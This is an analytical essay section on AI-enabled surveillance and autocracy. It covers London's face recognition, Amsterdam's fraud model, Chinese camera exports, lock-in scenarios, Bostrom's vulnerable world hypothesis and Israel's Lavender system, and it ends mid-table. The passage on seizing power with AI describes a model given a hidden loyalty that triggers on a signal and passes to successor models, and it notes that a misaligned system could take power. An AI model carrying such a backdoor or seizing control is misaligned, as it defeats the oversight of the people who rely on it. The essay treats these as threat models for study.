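Federal agencies also buy software and data directly. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement ordered ImmigrationOS from the data company Palantir for about $30 million. According to the contract documents, the software would help officials choose whom to deport and would track in near real time who had left the country. Bernard notes that such tools have drawn recent scrutiny. Most of the people targeted are not citizens, so they can't vote against the officials who use the tools.

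American law protects data less when the government buys it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations from his telephone company. The Supreme Court ruled that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. But in a 2021 memo to a senator, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data that anyone could buy.

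In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the immigration, customs and Secret Service agencies had bought and used phone-location data without following the department's privacy rules. These documents are good evidence that agencies buy location data and order systems that combine records, but they do not show how often the software picks the wrong person or how many deportations depended on it.

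### The police case for face recognition

British police and ministers argue that face recognition protects freedom as well as safety. In The Independent's *Shabana Mahmood defends rollout of live facial recognition to all police forces*, Home Secretary Mahmood argued that there is "no true liberty" if people are too afraid of crime to leave home. She planned to increase camera vans from 10 to 50. AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, as saying that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals".

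The Metropolitan Police say live face recognition has helped them arrest about 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024. In one case they cite, reported by Reuters, the cameras identified a convicted paedophile walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl, and he is now back in prison. According to police figures in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, officers scanned more than a million faces during 34 deployments in Westminster in 2025 and made 147 arrests, about one for every 7,000 faces.

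Fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon led to one arrest for every 2,700 faces scanned. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than a year earlier, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* reports that police found wanted people in less than half the time they needed with camera vans. Such time savings are attractive to the Metropolitan Police, which expected to lose 1,700 officers and staff. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports plans for similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

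The Croydon cameras may explain little of the fall in crime. Police made an arrest about every 35 minutes while the cameras were running, so 173 arrests imply about 100 hours of use, or roughly 2 percent of the six months. The cameras might have reduced crime anyway if they led to the imprisonment of a few prolific offenders, or if people did not know when they were on. But the published figures compare the area only with itself a year earlier, not with similar districts that had no cameras.

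A correct match does not always lead to an arrest. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking court orders or registration rules. The other 79 apparently did nothing that justified an arrest. Supporters can reasonably say such checks enforce court-imposed conditions. But the number of false alerts does not include these stops, so it understates how often police stop people who have committed no new offence.

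### A mistaken match and a court case

In February 2024, police cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, to a photograph of his brother. Holgate and Farbey (2026) recount in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that the brother was on bail for allegedly injuring Thompson. The officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

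In this case, human review identified a likely error but did not end the stop. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the force's use of the technology, told Reuters that no false alert had ever led to an arrest. That can be true even though officers detained Thompson in the street and threatened him with arrest.

The force says tests by the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant ethnic bias, but Biometric Update reports that critics dispute this analysis. In the force's 2025 annual report, eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Even if 40 percent of the people scanned were Black, a system with equal error rates would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten only about 1 percent of the time. Ten cases are too few to measure the difference precisely, and the makeup of the watchlist may explain some of it.

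Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The police had already decided to review their policy, and during the case they accepted that some of it was unclear. They published a new policy in September 2024 and later paid Thompson a settlement. The new policy allows live face recognition in three situations: at crime hotspots or places where people go missing, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present.

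The claimants then argued that the new policy still gave officers too much choice over where to put the cameras. The High Court rejected this argument in April. Its *Press Summary* (2026) says the judges found that the rules on watchlists, locations and senior approval prevented arbitrary decisions and were "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch.

Sania and colleagues judged British police less favourably than the court did, partly because a 2019 University of Essex audit found wide discretion and inconsistent procedures. The two judgments can both be right, because the court ruled on one force's newer written policy, while the study covers 13 forces and the audit concerned earlier trials. Even if the written policy is good, some officers may not follow it.

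The ruling was narrow in other ways. The claimants accepted that the police may use the technology in principle. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a separate claim under the equality duty that binds public bodies. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this left significant questions unanswered. The court also excluded expert evidence on how well the system works and how much of London it could cover, because these were not the legal questions before it. The ruling that the policy is lawful therefore does not mean that the judges found the system effective, fair or worth its cost.

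In November 2026, the government called the existing law "a vast patchwork". The Home Office announced plans for a specific law, independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology.

### Face recognition at protests

London's police first used live face recognition at a protest in May 2026, during an anti-immigration march. They told Reuters they had intelligence about a possible threat from someone attending. They put the cameras on the approaches to the march, not along its route. But people generally have to pass the approaches to join a march, so this reduced how long marchers were on camera more than it reduced how many were.

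In September, hundreds of masked men blocked roads in Dover and Portsmouth to protest against migrants arriving by boat. Some protesters allegedly assaulted police officers, but nobody was arrested at either demonstration. On 10 September, Shabana Mahmood told senior officers to make full use of face recognition, number-plate readers and other digital evidence to identify offenders, according to Eastern Eye's *Shabana Mahmood tells police to crack down on far-right, anti-migrant protests* (2026). Big Brother Watch described this as a call to use face recognition to police "lawful expression".

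Mahmood reportedly asked police to find people who had committed crimes, without specifically asking for live scanning of whole crowds. A search of recordings after an assault starts from an offence, while live cameras scan everyone who passes. But even a search for one attacker requires software to process the faces of the people around him. The High Court ruling offers little guidance on such searches, because it concerned only the London force's policy on live cameras.

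Masks limit both methods. Sampson, Britain's former biometrics commissioner, argues in *Masking protest* that police face recognition will have very little effect unless officers can require people to show their faces. A law that took effect in April 2026 lets police in England and Wales ban masks in a designated area during a protest, with a fine of up to £1,000, a month in prison or both. It exempts people who cover their faces for religion, health or work. AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests* reports that police used this power within days of Mahmood's call.

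The police have a strong case for identifying masked people who attack officers. LBC's *Ban face masks at far-right protests, Mahmood tells police ahead of demonstrations* quotes Andy Mariner, the national police lead for protests, saying offenders should "expect a knock on the door". But a mask ban covers everyone in the area who wants to hide their identity. Big Brother Watch points out that peaceful protesters may wear masks because they fear losing their jobs, being attacked in the press or having unjustified police files kept on them.

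The High Court accepted that face recognition can affect the rights to free expression and assembly. It relied partly on the London policy's requirement that officers consider chilling effects before each deployment. But officers have little evidence of how many people stay away because of the cameras.

### Why Amsterdam could stop

Amsterdam's welfare department built a model called SlimmeCheck ("Smart Check") to decide which benefit applications to investigate more closely for possible fraud. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic of an application, so a reviewer can see which characteristics led to a flag. This is much harder with a large neural network.

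During testing, the developers found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch or had a non-Western nationality. According to a 2025 *MIT Technology Review* investigation by Guo, Geiger and Braun, which Sania and colleagues cite, the developers then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others, until the model treated the groups more equally in tests. But in a pilot with real applications, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged more Dutch citizens and more women. The city gave up the project in late 2023.

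A model can pass a fairness test and still fail in use because new applicants may differ from those in the test data. For example, if past investigations mostly concerned single men but many new applicants are mothers with part-time jobs, adjusting the old cases gives little indication of how many of these women the model will wrongly flag.

Several things made SlimmeCheck easier to stop than Flock's network or London's cameras. One city department had built and owned it, and could end it without the agreement of thousands of customers. The department also ran a pilot before relying on the model, and outside evaluators worked with officials to test it against the process it was supposed to improve. Officials could then point to results showing that the model performed worse. Sania and colleagues argue that setting clear criteria for success before a pilot makes it easier for politicians to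 cancel a project without losing face.

Flock's network had no comparable pilot. In London, police can point to the rapists and violent offenders they arrested, so ending the surveillance is much politically riskier than ending an unsuccessful welfare pilot.

Amsterdam is still an encouraging case, because officials looked for errors and acted on what they found. But it is weaker evidence that a democracy will give up surveillance that works, because the model the city stopped was unfair and no better than the alternative. Officials did not have to decide whether to give up an accurate system because it was too intrusive.

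### Exports to weak democracies

Surveillance may have different effects where elections and courts are already weak. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,636 international face-recognition deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies accounted for 44 percent of China's deals and 24 percent of America's. China's exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, were not similarly skewed toward these countries.

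These countries were also more likely to buy from China during unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a deal in the same year. Imports had not clearly risen before the unrest, which supports the idea that unrest led governments to buy, but yearly data cannot show whether a particular purchase came before or after a protest in the same year. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese face recognition during unrest.

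The researchers then compared these purchases with changes in the quality of elections, using an index that covers questions such as whether the opposition could run and whether the media were biased. The table shows the change associated with one standard deviation more imports in years of high unrest. Among autocracies and weak democracies, the index typically varies by about 0.6 between countries.

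| Importing countries | Exporter | Change in election quality |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies | China | 0.53 to 0.70 lower |
| Mature democracies | China | From 0.16 lower to 0.29 higher, no consistent pattern |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | United States | 0.54 to 0.68 lower, but mostly not distinguishable from zero |

The decline among autocracies and weak democracies is correlated with the imports, but Beraja and colleagues say this does not show that the imports caused it, because a government that wants more control may buy cameras and restrict the opposition at the same time. Arms imports from China also rose during unrest, which fits this explanation. The estimates for American exports are about as large as those for Chinese ones, so the country that makes the software may matter less than the government that buys it.

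Another problem is that the index counts riots and violence around elections as signs of poor quality, so unrest can lower a country's score directly, whatever its government buys. The researchers partly address this by accounting for total unrest and by testing parts of the index separately, with similar results.

The finding for mature democracies is reassuring but imprecise. It covers only 45 countries, and in one version of the analysis the margin of error includes a decline of about 0.6, as large as the decline in weaker regimes. The data count deals, including sales to private companies, and don't measure how governments used the equipment.

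Beraja and colleagues also looked at which autocracies and weak democracies later became full democracies. One of the 21 countries that bought more Chinese face recognition during unrest became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the purchases made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11 percent of the time.

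## Could AI surveillance make an autocracy permanent?

AI surveillance alone is unlikely to make an autocracy permanent, because it does little about a ruler's death, a lost war or an empty treasury. The more serious worry is about a state in which AI also does the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. The result could be lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse, possibly for good. No such state exists yet, so the case for this worry rests on argument more than data:

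1. Autocracies end through revolt, splits in the elite, succession, defeat in war or economic failure.
2. AI surveillance makes some of these endings less likely, mainly revolts and plots.
3. AI that replaces soldiers, officials and workers makes more of them less likely.
4. A regime that no longer faces any of these threats lasts.

Autocracies can also end through gradual reform. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations. A permanent autocracy would therefore have to prevent gradual reform, including reform by its own leaders.

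Whether a regime is permanent matters separately from how many people suffer under it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes AI-enabled control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, from which humanity could eventually recover. It classes a "stable unremovable totalitarian regime" as an existential risk because recovery would be impossible.

Besides Kulveit and colleagues, three works supply much of the argument, and surveillance plays a different part in each. The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) is mainly about succession. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) whether advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), covers how a small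 group could seize power.

| Work | What would make the regime last | Part that surveillance plays |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Committed successors and no free rival countries | Minor, because it finds dissidents but does not keep leaders committed |
| Finnveden and colleagues | AI that preserves fixed goals and enforces them | Supporting, because AI guards must detect threats |
| Forethought | AI workers and soldiers loyal to a few people | Supporting, because it helps them find opponents |
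| Kulveit and colleagues | A state that no longer needs its people | One of several factors, because it makes protest less effective |

### How safe would a ruler have to be?

An autocracy can become much less likely to fall without becoming permanent. The hypothetical regime in the comparison with past autocracies had a 5 percent chance of falling each year, which dropped to 1 percent if AI removed every threat from protesters and insiders. The next table shows how long such regimes would last if the yearly risk stayed constant.

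| Chance of falling each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need to keep its yearly risk of losing power to about 0.07 percent. AI would therefore have to nearly eliminate every threat to the regime, including those unrelated to protest.

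Even a small chance that AI could make an autocracy permanent matters a lot. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that a regime's yearly risk of collapse would stay at 1 percent, but sees a 5 percent chance that AI surveillance would reduce it to 0.01 percent. By that estimate, the regime has about a 4.5 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, and almost all of that comes from the unlikely case. Studies of today's camera networks can't settle whether AI could have this effect, because they measure the average effects of much weaker technology.

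Caplan considered a more extreme outcome, in which a world totalitarian government emerges within the next thousand years and lasts for a thousand years or more. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave this a 5 percent probability, while acknowledging the "complexity and guesswork" involved. In his chapter, he also lowered the probability to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if the number fell to one. His estimates varied less with technology. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, he gave 3 percent if parents remained free to choose and 10 percent if governments regulated it extensively.

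These are one economist's judgments from before modern AI, and no dataset of past world governments exists to check them against. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for people who want to work on global problems, instead gives a verbal judgment in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that such outcomes are not "particularly likely". It expects a regime trying to make its rule permanent to face serious technical obstacles and resistance at home and abroad.

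### What surveillance does about plots and succession

Surveillance can make revolts less likely, but the best estimates from China show only a partial reduction in unrest, and Iran's cameras did not prevent an uprising. Surveillance may work better against plots within the elite, because a ruler has far fewer people to watch and a larger share of them are plotters.

Suppose 25 of 5,000 senior officials are plotting. A test that is right for 99 percent of plotters and 99 percent of loyal officials would flag about 25 plotters and 50 loyal officials. A third of those flagged would be plotters, compared with 1 percent in the earlier search for opponents among a million people. A ruler could dismiss all 75 and remove nearly every plotter. But once officials learn that the test also flags loyal people, some of them have a reason to act against the ruler before it flags them.

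The ruler also has to trust whoever runs the test. A security chief could leave his own allies off the list or invent evidence against a rival. The KGB's chairman, who controlled the surveillance system, joined the 1991 coup attempt against Gorbachev. Automating the analysis reduces the number of people who could manipulate the results, but it gives each of them more power.

Surveillance does even less to solve the problem of succession. Caplan argued that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but was unlikely to make totalitarian rule last longer. Soviet leaders could keep the population in fear by jailing relatively few people, as long as the leaders remained committed to the system. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors relaxed totalitarian rule.

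Caplan's explanation on Econlib (2005) is that a totalitarian state with free rivals faces a dilemma. It has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously behind, but leaders who see how people live elsewhere may lose faith in the system. He concluded that the great technological danger was "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". The great political danger, he thought, was movement towards world government, because it would leave no free rivals for leaders to compare their own system with.

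North Korea is a difficult case for this theory. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and passed power from father to son in 1994 and 2011, despite bordering a much richer and freer South Korea. The country fell far behind economically, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very risky. Hereditary succession and nuclear weapons can apparently do some of what Caplan expected from future technology, though the family has ruled for less than eighty years, far short of a thousand.

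### When the state no longer needs its people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, provide security and administer the law. They compare a future AI-powered state to today's "rentier states", which live on oil or other outside income, so they can pay off the army and the elite without taxing the public much.

Suppose a government collects 90 of every 100 dollars of its revenue from workers. If a third of them go on strike and pay nothing, it loses 30 dollars. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and workers only 20 dollars, the same strike costs the government about 7 dollars, so it has much less reason to negotiate.

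Kulveit and colleagues argue that soldiers and police restrain a ruler because they can refuse orders and because a government that badly harms the groups they come from risks a coup. AI surveillance adds to the danger of permanent autocracy by helping the state stop unrest before it builds up, but autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints even without surveillance. AI could also replace the clerks and judges who now use their discretion to apply rules less harshly.

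This can happen without anyone planning it. Countries may automate their armies and government offices because their rivals do, and each step may bring benefits, such as less crime and quicker services. Attempts to protect people can also make the problem worse. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people avoid poverty but come to depend on the government, while the government depends less on them.

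This process would not necessarily make a dictator secure, since politicians could lose influence too. Kulveit and colleagues describe leaders who still sign the decisions but rely on AI systems to propose, write and interpret laws. The outcome might be a state that nobody can remove and no human really runs, rather than the lasting rule of one person or party.

The scenario also depends on AI development continuing throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. This assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could cause strikes, sabotage or a financial crash, any of which could stop the investment that new AI systems require. But an interruption would restore people's influence only if they could still do the work that AI had taken over.

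### Seizing power with AI

Forethought's report describes a faster route, in which a few people deliberately use AI to take over. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that an army or ministry later adopts. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

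Secret loyalty would be particularly hard to deal with, because investigators would have to find a behaviour that the system had never shown. Suppose an executive at an AI company adds a hidden instruction to a model, which then helps to write the software for military drones. The drones could pass every test and obey their commanders for years, until the executive gave a signal. If the model also helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

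A successful coup would not by itself make the new regime last. In a discussion of Forethought's report on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that anyone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI, because they can't easily use humans to control it at the same time. This makes it easier for a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, to take power for itself. If the reader is right, a would-be dictator has a reason to hesitate, but the dictator might also fall without the public regaining any influence.

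### Could AI preserve a ruler's goals?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman address succession most directly. They suppose that people will build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the mental work humans can. A ruler could have such a system learn and digitally store a detailed account of his goals. When new questions arose after his death, officials or other AI systems could consult that account instead of interpreting his speeches.

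Digital storage solves part of this problem because copies can correct one another. Suppose a system keeps three copies, and each year every copy has an independent 1 percent chance of developing an error at a given place in the data. If the system follows the majority and then repairs the faulty copy, the yearly chance of a wrong result there is about 0.03 percent, or about 0.001 percent with five copies. Human institutions have no comparable way to correct errors, since each generation of officials learns the rules slightly differently.

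The institution would also need to enforce its goals, and the authors assume that AI workers can replace human police, soldiers and administrators. They conclude that such an institution could probably last for millions of years if the world's major powers set it up and gave it enough force to defend itself. They are claiming that this would be technically possible, not that anyone will do it.

But accurate copies don't guarantee good judgment. A ruler might demand both economic growth and complete obedience without saying what to do when they conflict. If the AI misunderstood him from the start, every copy would misunderstand him in the same way. Error correction also fails if the copies share a cause of error, such as a flaw that lets an attacker change all of them.

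In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his own case that this century could shape the very long future. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said no detailed technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 work by Riedel and his colleagues partly fills that gap, but its assumptions about who would hold power are much harder to test than its points about storage.

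### Why such a regime might still fall

War is the clearest obstacle to a permanent autocracy, because surveillance at home cannot stop a stronger foreign army. An automated state might also be easier to disable in some ways than one run by people. If its police depend on a few data centres and imported chips, an enemy could cut the power or blockade the chips. Finnveden and colleagues' estimate of millions of years therefore depends on the major powers cooperating, or on one power having defeated the rest. An autocracy in a single country could still last a very long time if nuclear weapons deterred its rivals.

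Rulers also make mistakes that obedience can't fix, such as starting a war they can't win. An AI adviser could tell a ruler what his ministers won't, because it has no career to protect. But the ruler decides how to train it, and if he rewards pleasing answers, it will flatter him too. Even an honest AI could be wrong, because it would rely on records written partly by people afraid to report bad news.

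Dissidents can use AI too. A language model could rewrite a leaflet to disguise the author's style, translate it into a minority language, or search leaked budgets for evidence of corruption. A model on a dissident's own computer could do this without sending anything to a company. But the government has much more computing power, as well as the identity registers and the police. AI is therefore more likely to help dissidents hide and publish than to let them match what the state can do. A ruler could also ban or inspect powerful computers.

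All these objections concern how long one regime lasts, but a country can stay autocratic while its regimes keep falling. Carrozza and colleagues warn that face-recognition networks connected to national identity databases may outlast the governments that bought them. A general who overthrows a president, for example, would take control of the same networks.

Suppose an autocratic regime has a 5 percent chance of falling each year, and half the time another autocracy replaces it. The country then has a 2.5 percent chance of becoming free each year, so the expected wait is 40 years. If inherited surveillance helped new autocrats so much that another autocracy followed 90 percent of the time, the expected wait would be 200 years, even though each regime would still last only 20 years on average. Autocracy could therefore last a very long time without loyal robots or an immortal ruler. The 90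 percent figure is invented, though, and nobody has shown that inherited camera networks have this effect.

### When safety itself favours surveillance

Most arguments about AI and lasting autocracy treat surveillance as part of the danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the main argument for seeing it as a possible protection. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been useful or mixed, but humanity could draw a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and it cannot put the ball back.

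One of his examples is a set of home biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions. Among billions of people, a few would probably want to. Punishing them afterwards would be too late, so the police would have to stop every attempt in advance, which would require them to know what people were doing in their own homes.

Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras that everyone wears constantly. AI would analyse the images and alert human officers to apparent danger. He calculated that, at about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global economic output. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He claims that a general ability to survive "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require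 better ways of solving global coordination problems and very effective preventive policing, which mass surveillance would have to support.

The police would have to be extremely reliable. If ten people a year tried to use such a weapon, there would be 1,000 attempts in a century. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all of them, the police could miss only about one attempt in 9,500. They would have to set a low threshold for alerts and accept many false alarms.

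False alarms would be easier to resolve here than in a search for future dissidents, because an officer can check whether a flask contains a virus or home-brewed beer. But the necklaces would also record every private meeting, and the rulers could search those recordings for opponents.

Critics often treat Bostrom's idea as a recommendation. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that Bostrom's claim is narrower and conditional. Bostrom wrote that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true". The essay's author accepted that Bostrom presents this as one consideration among others and does not conclude that the world should build the system.

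Deciding whether to adopt worldwide surveillance would require weighing the protection it offers against the risk of tyranny. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a black ball that would destroy civilisation, and surveillance would halve it, reducing the risk by 5 percentage points. If the same system raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1 to 8 percent, it would add 7 points, and anyone who considered the two outcomes equally bad should reject it. If the chance of a black ball were 20 percent, the reduction would be 10 points, and the same person should accept it. The example shows what the disagreement is about but doesn't settle it, because nobody knows any of these numbers well.

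Caplan's estimates suggest the added risk could be large. He warned in 2008 that turning to world government to manage global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that monitoring and enforcement bodies could prevent the misuse of dangerous technology but would also concentrate power that a totalitarian group might capture.

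Surveillance of individuals would also do little about some of Bostrom's other cases, such as a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever country strikes first, because the danger there comes from governments. Narrower controls could deal with some threats from individuals, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to check what their customers order. The argument for watching everyone is strongest for a weapon that people could make from household goods, because narrower controls would fail against it. Bostrom does not claim to know that such a weapon is possible.

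### What would mark the change?

More cameras, better face recognition or a longer watchlist would strengthen an autocracy but not make it permanent, because the ruler would still need people to act on what the software finds and would have to keep enough armed people loyal. The clearest sign that this had changed would be machines, commanded by one person or a small group, that could defeat a mutiny by the country's own soldiers and police.

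To judge whether an autocracy could become permanent, outsiders could examine the equipment and command structure of the forces that guard the capital. They would need to know whether those forces could keep fighting without human crews, mechanics and suppliers, and whether anyone outside the ruler's circle could switch them off. Armed robots would be weak evidence of permanence if hundreds of technicians had to keep them running and could refuse.

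Even a ruler with such forces could go bankrupt or die. To be permanent, the regime would also need income that does not depend on its people's work, and a way to pass on command of the machines without a struggle among the heirs. Even if its own people could not remove it, it would not be permanent if foreign countries could still defeat it.

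## What should AI safety measure in a surveillance deployment?

AI safety researchers often start by testing what a model can do. For surveillance, they also need to measure the deployment around the model, because one city can use software to find lost children while another uses the same software to jail large numbers of people. The most useful measurements cover what data a system can access and what happens to people after it flags them.

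### Why testing the model is not enough

In a capability test, researchers give a model tasks with known answers and count how many it gets right. NIST's face-recognition tests work this way. They measure how often software confuses two strangers, but the number of innocent people a state punishes by mistake also depends on its officials. A rough estimate is

people wrongly punished = N × f × (1 − c) × d

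Here N is the number of innocent people the system checks and f is the share it wrongly flags. Reviewers catch a share c of those mistakes, and officials punish a share d of the people who remain flagged.

Suppose two cities each check five million innocent people with the same software, which wrongly flags one in 10,000, or 500 people. In one city, reviewers catch 90 percent of the mistakes and officials punish a tenth of the remaining 50 people, so five innocent people suffer. In the other, reviewers catch only 10 percent and officials punish all 450 people who remain flagged. A capability test would give both cities the same result because it measures only how often the software wrongly flags people.

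The formula also leaves out people whom the software identifies correctly. If a government uses the software to arrest everyone who attends a lawful vigil, greater accuracy leads to more arrests of peaceful people.

Even weak software can cause great harm. Sania and colleagues found that authoritarian uses do not depend on highly capable models, and simple rules decided many detentions in Xinjiang. Capability tests still matter, partly because better software lets governments learn more from old recordings. Researchers should therefore test new models on the kinds of data that governments already hold.

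### Can technical safeguards help?

Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, identify four politically important features of AI surveillance. The first three are that it takes in data on whole populations, reaches conclusions in ways that outsiders cannot inspect, and automates predictions and decisions. They describe the fourth in one place as having no human in the loop and in another as working in real time. These are different properties, since London's cameras work in real time but an officer decides whether to stop someone. Anyone monitoring a system should record its speed and the human role separately.

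The four features describe many systems, but they would make a poor checklist for danger. Xinjiang's platform used simple rules and human investigators, and it was extremely harmful even though it did not fully have all four features.

Barez and colleagues want machine learning researchers to work on privacy protection, explanations of decisions, and tools that help people avoid surveillance. Their main privacy method is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that one person's record has little effect on them. For any possible result, the probability with that person's record in the data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, where a smaller ε gives more privacy.

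If ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.105. An analyst who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a man's record is in the data could raise that estimate only to about 1.1 percent after seeing the result. This would protect him well in published counts of metro passengers. But police who search for his face want the information that differential privacy hides, so a useful face search cannot offer him this guarantee. Barez and colleagues also accept that the method cannot stop a government from forcing people to install cameras.

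Explanations could help courts. A developer might prove, for example, that an applicant's nationality changes a fraud score by no more than a fixed amount. But an explanation helps only if someone with power over the decision is willing to act on it. Amsterdam's welfare model was easy to explain and still treated groups unfairly in its pilot. Officials in Xinjiang recorded reasons for many detentions, but those records did not protect the people detained.

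Tools for avoiding surveillance include patterns that confuse face recognition and software that disguises internet traffic. Barez and colleagues argue that even a partial loss of accuracy makes repression more expensive. However, police can keep a recording until better software can defeat the disguise, a problem the researchers list as unsolved. Using such a tool can also attract attention, as going off-grid did in Xinjiang.

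Another of their proposals is more useful for monitoring. Each time a system produced a result, it would add a cryptographic proof to a log that nobody could alter unnoticed. Auditors could check how officials had used the system, but they could not tell from the log whether an officer had a good reason for a search or had thought about the result before acting on it.

### Lavender and human review on paper

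Reports about Israel's Lavender system show why a rule requiring human review is weak evidence that anyone reviews decisions properly. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported in April 2024 that the military had used Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) summarises their account. Developers trained the software on data about known members, such as photographs, phone records and social connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets.

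Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the military's digital tools apparently relied on surveillance data about all Palestinian residents of Gaza, some of it collected before the war. The state therefore already held records on nearly everyone, which made a list of this size possible.

Intelligence officers reported spending 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending an hour on each would take one person about 18 years. One officer said reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp", according to Longreads (2024).

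The officers also knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. This probably means that about 10 percent of the people on the list, or 3,700, did not belong there, because wrongly flagging 10 percent of all innocent people in Gaza would have produced a list of around 200,000 names. The officers' main check, that the target was male, could not catch most of these mistakes, because men who are not militants pass it too.

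The error rate also depends on the definition of a militant. Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* cites reports that the military loosened its definition of a Hamas operative and that Lavender marked police and civil defence workers. If an auditor counts a police officer as a correct match, the measured error rate falls even though the danger to civilians grows. Lavender also reportedly treated people as suspicious if they frequently changed phones and addresses, although people often do both during a war.

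The IDF, Israel's military, denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. Meyer writes that his publication, *Fortune*, could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims without access to the systems.

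The military and the officers directly contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. On human review, the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be true if officers broke the rules. Records of how long each review took and how many targets the analysts rejected would be much better evidence than either account.

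According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate how analysts had obtained their intelligence, so commanders may not have known whether a claim came from a person or a program. Without knowing that, a commander cannot judge how much checking the claim still needs.

Anyone assessing a system like Lavender needs to examine the rules for using force as well as the accuracy of the list, because better identification would not have removed the main danger to families. In Meyer's summary, officers could accept 15 or 20 bystander deaths for one junior militant, and other automated systems signalled when a target had reached home. Experts interviewed by +972 Magazine stressed that people made these choices. The military said it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive harm to civilians.

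### Eleven indicators

The table lists measurements that would help outsiders judge a deployment, with those likely to give the earliest warning at the top.

| Indicator | What it shows | How to measure it | How officials could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases linked | How complete a file the state can build on one person | Count the databases an officer can search through the system | Keep databases separate on paper but let officers search them all |
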